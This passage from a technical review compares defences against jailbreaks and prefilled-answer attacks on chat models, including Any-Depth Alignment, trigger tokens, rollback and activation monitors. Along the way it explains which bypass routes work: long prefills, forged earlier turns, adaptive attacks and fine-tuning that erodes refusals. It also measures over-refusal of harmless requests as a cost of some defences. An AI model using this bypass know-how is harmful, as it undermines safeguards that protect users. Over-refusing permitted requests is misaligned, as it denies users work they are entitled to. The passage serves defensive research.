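Only rows from the same study can be compared with any confidence. With no attack or defence, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 49.1% of requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark harmfully according to Banerjee and colleagues, but 0% according to Wang and colleagues. That gap is as large as Saffron-1's whole improvement in the table. The judges' different instructions may explain much of the gap. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the response raised ethical concerns, whereas Wang and colleagues had another model rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

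Prefill results also vary between studies that use the same openings. With 40 prefilled tokens, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 57.0% on Llama 2 7B, and Wang and colleagues measured 34.6%. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings. The difference in log-odds is 0.9 nats, more than half of the 1.6 nats by which SSD improved on the undefended model at that length.

Rates of needless refusal are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report that SafeDecoding raised the rate on Llama 2 7B from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when they searched for refusal phrases. Banerjee and colleagues report a rise from 17.8% to 80.3%. SafeDecoding could therefore add a modest number of refusals or make the model useless for sensitive topics. SSD raised the rate only slightly on both of Wang and colleagues' measures, by 0.8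 and 3.6 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues measured SSD's apparent time saving against a large model that generated text in the ordinary way. Speculative sampling without the safety correction might save as much time or more. The comparison shows that SSD need not slow down an existing system, but it doesn't show how much time, if any, the safety correction adds.

### What a fixed set of attacks can prove

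A fixed attack can show that a defence fails. SafeDecoding clearly failed against a simple prefill attack, where it made almost no difference. A low attack success rate is harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one prompt attack succeeded on none of 50 requests against SafeDecoding on Vicuna. If future requests resembled those 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. This estimate doesn't cover an attacker who changes the attack after seeing it fail.

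An adaptive attacker targets the *defended* model, where a different prompt may work best. Suppose one hostile prompt produces a base harm rate of 95%, and the defence lowers the log-odds of harm by 5 nats. A second prompt produces a base harm rate of 70% but makes the reward model less accurate, so the defence lowers the log-odds by only 0.5 nats. A researcher who selected attacks on the undefended model would choose the first prompt and report a defended harm rate of 11%. An adaptive attacker would choose the second and succeed 59% of the time.

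In evaluations, adaptive attackers have generally bypassed defences that look strong against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work that got past 12 such defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The fixed attacks used templates, while the adaptive ones adjusted to the results they got against each defence. The study recorded the most successful attack of each kind. Averaged over the defences on Qwen3-4B, the success rate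 was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks.

The gap on Qwen3-4B is about one nat of log-odds. A gap of that size would cancel a good part of the 1.5 to 3.5 nats that SSD gained after prefills, but the gap may be larger or smaller for defences that change decoding. An attacker facing SSD has to influence two models at once, and one facing Saffron-1 has to deal with both the base model and the reward model. This could make it harder to adapt the attack, or it could give the attacker another component to exploit.

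A useful adaptive test would also specify what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, for example, the attacker receives the defence's explanations or responses but cannot change the defence. For prefills, even a simple test with much longer openings would be informative, because SSD's success rates rose between 10 and 40 tokens on all four models, and a caller who is allowed to prefill an answer can use more than 40.

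## Tests of defences that change the context

A reward tilt lowers the log-odds of harm by at most λR nats from the value set by the context. A defender who runs the decoding can also change that value by adding text to the context. Suppose a prefill has raised the base harm rate to 0.9999, so that a tilt that divides the odds of harm by 1000 leaves the rate at 0.91. If the defender first inserts a few tokens that lower the base rate to 0.5, the same tilt brings it down to 0.001.

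Mathematically, inserted text could move the log-odds by any amount or not at all. The effect depends on what the model has learned to write after such text. A few words can have a large effect. The refusal openings that Qi and colleagues gave to pretrained models lowered the log-odds of harm by up to 6.4 nats, almost as much as this tilt.

### Starting the assistant's turn again

A chat model receives a conversation as one text in which special tokens mark whose turn it is. Safety training has its greatest effect just after the assistant header, the tokens that open the model's own turn. A prefill puts harmful text between the header and the first token the model generates. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, insert the header again in the middle of the answer. This puts the model back at the start of a turn, but with the harmful text already in its context.

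Their method, ADA, has two variants. In the rethinking variant, the software copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

In the probe variant, the model writes nothing after the inserted header. A linear classifier reads the model's internal state at one of the header tokens and stops the answer if it classifies the state as harmful. This variant doesn't tilt the distribution, because it leaves the probabilities of the possible continuations unchanged.

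To test both, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every harmful request, then used the first part of its long answers as prefills. The table gives the share of requests that Gemma 2 9B refused, or that a classifier flagged, after 500 harmful tokens. Deeper alignment trains the model to recover mid-answer. Self-Defense prompts the model to judge whether its answer so far was harmful, and the two guard models are separate safety classifiers.

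| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | Needless refusals or flags, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Deeper alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-Defense | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
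| ADA, rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| ADA, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

On AdvBench, rethinking raised the log-odds of refusal by 7.8 nats. If every request had the same 0.4% chance of being refused, best-of-N with a perfect reward would need about 600 complete answers to match this, while the rethinking variant needed 20 tokens. This is the clearest case so far of a change of context producing refusals that searching the original distribution would hardly ever find.

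But the rows measure somewhat different things. Without a defence or with deeper alignment, the model had to write a recognisable refusal phrase within 50 tokens. The guard models and the probe only had to identify 500 tokens of harmful text as harmful, which is presumably easier than getting a model to stop writing it.

For the guard models and both ADA variants, the last column counts only the harmless requests that the check itself flagged. Gemma refuses 14% of XSTest by itself, and the probe can't reverse those refusals, so a user of the protected model would see 14.0% to 14.4% of these requests refused. Llama Guard 4 does well on XSTest, but it flagged 13.2% of answers on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, compared with 0.3% for the probe.

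The probe's near-perfect scores on prefills may also partly reflect where the text came from. A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful training examples and the test prefills, while the harmless examples came from elsewhere. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's writing style as well as harm. The tests with hostile prompts are fairer in this respect because the target model writes the harmful text itself.

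### Why a second header has any effect

Zhang and colleagues found that the header has more effect in the middle of an answer than at the beginning, so it must do more than remind the model to refuse. At the end of the prompt, the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. The states at an inserted header separated more cleanly further into the answer, presumably because the text so far made the user's intent clearer. A classifier on these states reached over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples across several model families, while classifiers that read the last ordinary token did consistently worse.

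In one example on Gemma, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header. This fits the idea that the model has the relevant knowledge but uses it only where training taught it to. However, the evidence comes from a single prompt, and the tool for finding the features was developed on the pretrained Gemma, not the chat version.

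The effect extends to at least one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after a 100-token prefill, and between 0% and 15% after the longest ones. With the rethinking variant, Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates of over 95% in their main text and at least 90% in their appendix, for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. They couldn't use the probe because Anthropic's interface doesn't reveal internal states, and they had to imitate the header by adding a second assistant message after the prefill.

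### Any-Depth Alignment against hostile prompts

With an adversarial prompt, the model writes the start of the answer itself, so the software has to detect harmful text as it appears. Zhang and colleagues ran a check every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check led to a refusal. The table shows averages over four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No defence | ADA, rethinking | ADA, probe | Granite Guardian | Fall in log-odds from rethinking |
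|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.9 nats |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.6 nats |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.5 nats |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.7 nats |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.5 nats |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that rethinking reduced attack success by roughly 3 nats on every model. This doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that rethinking works better on better-aligned models. The final success rates do suggest that conclusion, but Ministral ended at 60% mostly because the attacks had already pushed it to 98%. On JailbreakBench the reductions were also similar, between 2.4 and 3.1 nats. So here a change of context behaved much like a tilt of fixed strength, and an attacker who can shift the model far enough can overcome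 it.

The probe stops an answer regardless of what the model would have written next, so it has no such pattern, and its errors matter instead. The abstract reports an attack success rate below 3%. That holds for four of the five models on AdvBench but for none on JailbreakBench, where the rates range from 3.5% to 8.0% and Granite Guardian did better than the probe on all five models.

The probe's advantage is mainly that it needs little time and memory. Checking a 10,000-token answer takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a guard model that has to read the whole text. But frequent checks make a mistake more likely. If each check wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, independently of the others, the software would cut off a third of harmless 10,000-token answers. The published tests on harmless answers only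 go up to 600 tokens.

Developers often fine-tune a model on their own data, and 50 steps of training on harmless instructions lowered a deeply aligned Gemma's refusal rate after 100 prefilled tokens from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught over 99% of those prefills after 1,000 steps. But the success rate of one prompt attack against the probe rose from 2% to 34% when the check used the original weights, and to 44% when it used the fine-tuned weights. This difference between prefills and prompt attacks would be expected if the probe had learned the prefills' style. It could also come from the scoring, which counts any answer that no check flags as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless.

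### Choosing the first word of every answer

The defender can also write the start of the answer before the attacker's prompt can influence it. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with a single token, in effect prefilling it. They collect 72 refusals from a model, count their first tokens, and draw the first token of every later answer from those counts. For Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 the token was always "I", and for Llama 2 it was "I" 87.5% of the time. The model writes the rest normally, so answers to harmless questions also start with "I".

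Averaged over eight attacks on the prompt, the success rate fell from 78.5% to 8.0% on Vicuna, from 50.8% to 15.0% on Qwen 2.5 and from 11.0% to 1.0% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, one token lowered the log-odds of success by 3.7 nats. The scoring looked for refusal phrases, many of which start with "I", so the method could have improved its score somewhat without making the answers less harmful. However, two people read 50 supposedly harmless answers per model and found none that turned harmful. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell on most attacks.

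As a control, Gu and colleagues replaced the token with "Hi", which fits a refusal and a compliant answer equally well. Under one attack on Vicuna, the success rate was 88% without a defence, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with the real token. In log-odds, "Hi" accounts for 2.2 of the 4.7 nats of protection, although Gu and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. Nearly half of the protection on Vicuna thus came from preventing the opening that the attack was designed to produce, rather than from the choice of token. On Llama 2, "Hi" left the success rate at 18%, while the real token reduced it to zero.

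Fixing the first four tokens instead of only the first improved safety by about 3%, but it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 23.5%, compared with 1.5% for a single token. Fixing a single token also raised needless refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 20.8% on Gemma, though by only one or two points on the other three models. Qwen's score on a programming benchmark fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after the researchers had stripped the introductory sentence from its answers. Accuracy in arithmetic hardly changed.

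Gu and colleagues also tried attacks that took the defence into account. One, which optimised the prompt with full knowledge of the fixed token, never succeeded on 20 requests. But they optimised its prompts on Llama 2 and reused them on the other three models, so only the Llama 2 result tests an attacker who knows the target model. Zero successes in 20 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%.

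The defender cannot apply the method directly to a prefilled response, because the caller has already written the first token. They would first have to open a new turn and place the trigger token there, which would be close to the rethinking variant of ADA.

### Examples placed before the request

A defender who can't change the decoding may still be able to add text before the prompt. Xue and colleagues gave models a few examples of harmful questions with safe answers and then applied a six-token prefill. They compared examples in which the answer refuses at once with examples in which it starts to comply and then turns back with a word like "however".

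| Model, AdvBench | No examples | Immediate refusals | Answers that turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 90.4% | 91.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 88.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 24.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 93.1% | 60.8% |

These attack success rates were measured with a list of refusal phrases. Examples of immediate refusal did not help, because they show the model how to begin a response and the prefill has already fixed the beginning. The other examples change the distribution over what follows a compliant start, which the prefill leaves open. For Vicuna the fall is 5.3 nats, without any training.

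The protection carries over poorly to other requests. On SorryBench, a different set of harmful requests, the same kind of example only lowered Vicuna 13B from 78.0% to 61.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 57.3% to 53.1%. Xue and colleagues suspect that the examples have to resemble the request, which a defender can't arrange for new requests. Increasing the number of these examples from two to sixteen helped, and they suggest eight as a compromise. Adding more examples of immediate refusal still made little or no difference.

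They also combined the prefill with a hostile prompt. With the better examples in place, and with a model judging success, prefills alone succeeded 10% of the time on Vicuna 7B, and 72% to 78% when combined with one of three prompt attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose from 0% to between 30% and 59%. The examples are only one part of the context, and the attacker's prompt comes after them.

The main drawback is that the examples that stopped prefills also made most of the models refuse many harmless questions. Larger models did no better. Xue and colleagues call this over-caution the main obstacle to using the method. It probably occurs because the context already contains eight answers that break off into a refusal, which makes another refusal more likely whatever the question.

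### Rolling back and trying again

Adding the new text only after something has gone wrong should leave most harmless answers unchanged. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) withholds roughly the latest 40 tokens of an answer from the user while a guard model checks them. If the guard model flags them, the software deletes them and the model writes that part again, up to a set number of times.

CARE is a useful experiment because what the model should do differently on the second attempt is a separate choice. The software can sample again from the same context. It can also show the model its own unsafe text, ask for a brief self-criticism, and insert that self-criticism into the answer before continuing. Hu and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen 2.5 7B with requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The undefended model answered harmfully 12.3% of the time. Quality is the share of comparisons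 with GPT-4o's answers that a GPT-4o judge decided in the method's favour.

| What follows the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample from the same context | 10.1% | 58.3 |
| A fixed apologetic phrase, then a new sample | 6.1% | 55.2 |
| A self-criticism in any wording | 5.8% | 54.7 |
| A self-criticism starting with the fixed phrase | 4.5% | 56.0 |

Sampling again up to five times barely helped, probably because the text before the deleted tokens already made a harmful answer likely, so most new samples were harmful too. Misses by the guard can't explain this result, because the same guard brought the rate down to 4.5% once the context changed. Changing the wording of the fixed phrase made almost no difference.

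CARE also allows a rare direct comparison between changing the context and reweighting tokens. As an alternative to self-criticism after a rollback, Hu and colleagues tried Args decoding, which scores candidate tokens with a reward from the guard model, much as a token-by-token tilt does. At the strongest setting tested, it left 6.6% of answers harmful, compared with 4.5% for self-criticism, at almost the same quality. When they applied the same reweighting to every token of every answer, 11.6% were harmful.

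Another alternative subtracts the preferences of a harmful model, roughly as SafeInfer does. When Hu and colleagues applied this everywhere at full strength, 6.6% of answers were harmful and the quality score fell to 0.01. Applying it only after a rollback gave a harm rate of 4.6% and a quality score of 49.6. Part of the quality loss from strong reweighting therefore comes from using it where it isn't needed.

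Deleting more text worked better than making more attempts. With a buffer of 20 tokens, extra attempts lowered the harm rate to about 4.5% but no further. With larger buffers, a single attempt lowered it to about 1%, but the user waits longer before seeing any text. A longer rollback removes more of the harmful text from the context and leaves room for a longer correction.

This matters for prefills, which these tests didn't include. The software can delete what the model has written, but the attacker's opening stays unless the provider deletes that too, which in effect means not accepting the prefill. If the opening stays, a self-criticism could still lead the model to stop complying, as the inserted header does.

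### Watching the answer without changing it

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works without changing the context, but like the ADA probe it relies on a signal that becomes available only once the model has started to answer. The method first records typical internal states for harmless and for harmful instructions. As the model writes, the method scores how far its states are moving from the harmless group towards the harmful one, averaging over several layers and recent tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the target model itself classifies the text so far as safe or unsafe. The answer ends if the text is classified as unsafe, and otherwise the score resets.

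Across twelve attacks, the monitor cut the average success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama 2 7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna 7B. It added 5.2 milliseconds per token. On XSTest, where Vicuna already refused 37%, it raised needless refusals by 1.5 percentage points. Most of this precision comes from the judge in the second step. Without it, false alarms on harmless requests rose by 18.4 points.

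Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that TrajGuard outperforms guard models, which did much worse on disguised requests. But they gave the guard models only the prompts, whereas TrajGuard also had the answer. Granite Guardian's results in the tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a guard model that reads the answer would compare much better with TrajGuard.

The two studies also disagree about where the signal is. Zhang and colleagues found that the states of ordinary tokens became harder to separate as the answer went on, and that only an inserted header made them separable. Liu and colleagues found that the states of ordinary tokens drift steadily towards the harmful group. Both findings could hold if averaging over eight tokens and eight layers recovers a signal that can't be detected from a single token, but neither study has tested this.

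None of the twelve attacks used a prefill. The monitor typically needed 18 to 33 tokens of text to stop an attack, and about 86 for the slowest, so the user may already have received a few harmful sentences. After a prefill, it could in principle start with the attacker's own text. Liu and colleagues leave open how well it would work against an attacker who knows about the monitor and can optimise against the internal states.

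### A safer context during training only

The safer reference prompts of Su and colleagues, whose method is called E-RLHF, change the context at a different time. If x_s is the safer version of a harmful prompt x, the ideal result of their training is

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x_s) · exp(λ·r(x,y))

The reward still depends on the real prompt, but the base distribution is conditioned on the safer prompt x_s. If the reference model complies less often after x_s, the tilt has to move less probability away from compliance.

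The average attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 42.00% with ordinary preference training to 36.95%. It fell for the plain requests and for all ten attacks, by between 1.75 and 10.5 percentage points. This consistency is encouraging, but the average change is only 0.2 nats. The change may be small partly because the safer version is just the original request with a sentence about ethical standards in front. A reference model without much safety training may well answer that version anyway.

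They also tried adding the sentence to every training prompt, including harmless ones, and safety got worse. They take this as evidence that the gain comes from changing the reference on harmful prompts alone. A possible explanation is that training relies on contrasts in the data. If every prompt has the same addition, the reference model becomes more cautious on all of them, and nothing in the data ties that caution to harmful requests.

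So the method must distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is fairly easy during training because no attacker has disguised the prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled them. A defender swapping the prompt at decoding time would have to recognise hostile prompts as they arrive, which is the problem the defence was supposed to solve. The two approaches can work together, though, as Su and colleagues report that adding a protective system prompt at run time made their trained model even safer.

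### Refusing to accept prefills

The simplest way to change the context is for the provider to reject any request that supplies the start of the answer, so that the model always begins right after the header. In the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues tested, prefilling forty harmful tokens raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 57.0%, and this defence would undo the whole rise. It takes no extra computation, needs no reward model, and has no threshold for an attacker to cross.

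Anthropic's interface accepted prefills for Claude Sonnet 4 when Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't support them. DeepSeek documents prefilling as a beta feature.

A provider that wants to keep the feature for its legitimate uses could instead run one check at the end of the supplied text, before the model writes anything. The ADA probe or a guard model could do this, and a single check adds little delay. It would miss openings that look harmless but still commit the model to complying, so the provider would need further checks during the answer to catch those.

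Rejecting prefills also doesn't stop callers who send the conversation history from writing the model's earlier answers, which they can often do. The model then starts a new turn after the forged text, which is roughly the position in which the rethinking variant of ADA recovered most refusals. A forged earlier answer may therefore be less dangerous than a prefill of the same length, but the ADA results are weaker evidence for histories that an attacker has designed to work even after a new turn begins.

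The rule can't be enforced for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model decides what comes after the header. That person can also leave out inserted headers, trigger tokens and monitors, so Zhang and colleagues recommend ADA only where an operator controls the software. Of these methods, only E-RLHF can't be left out in this way, because its effect is in the weights, though further fine-tuning could weaken it.

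The rule also does nothing against hostile prompts. The attacker writes only the request and the model writes the compliant opening itself, so an interface that checks who wrote the opening would find nothing wrong. A prompt can make such an opening almost as certain as a prefill does. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, hostile prompts succeeded between 47% and 98% of the time on average without any prefill.
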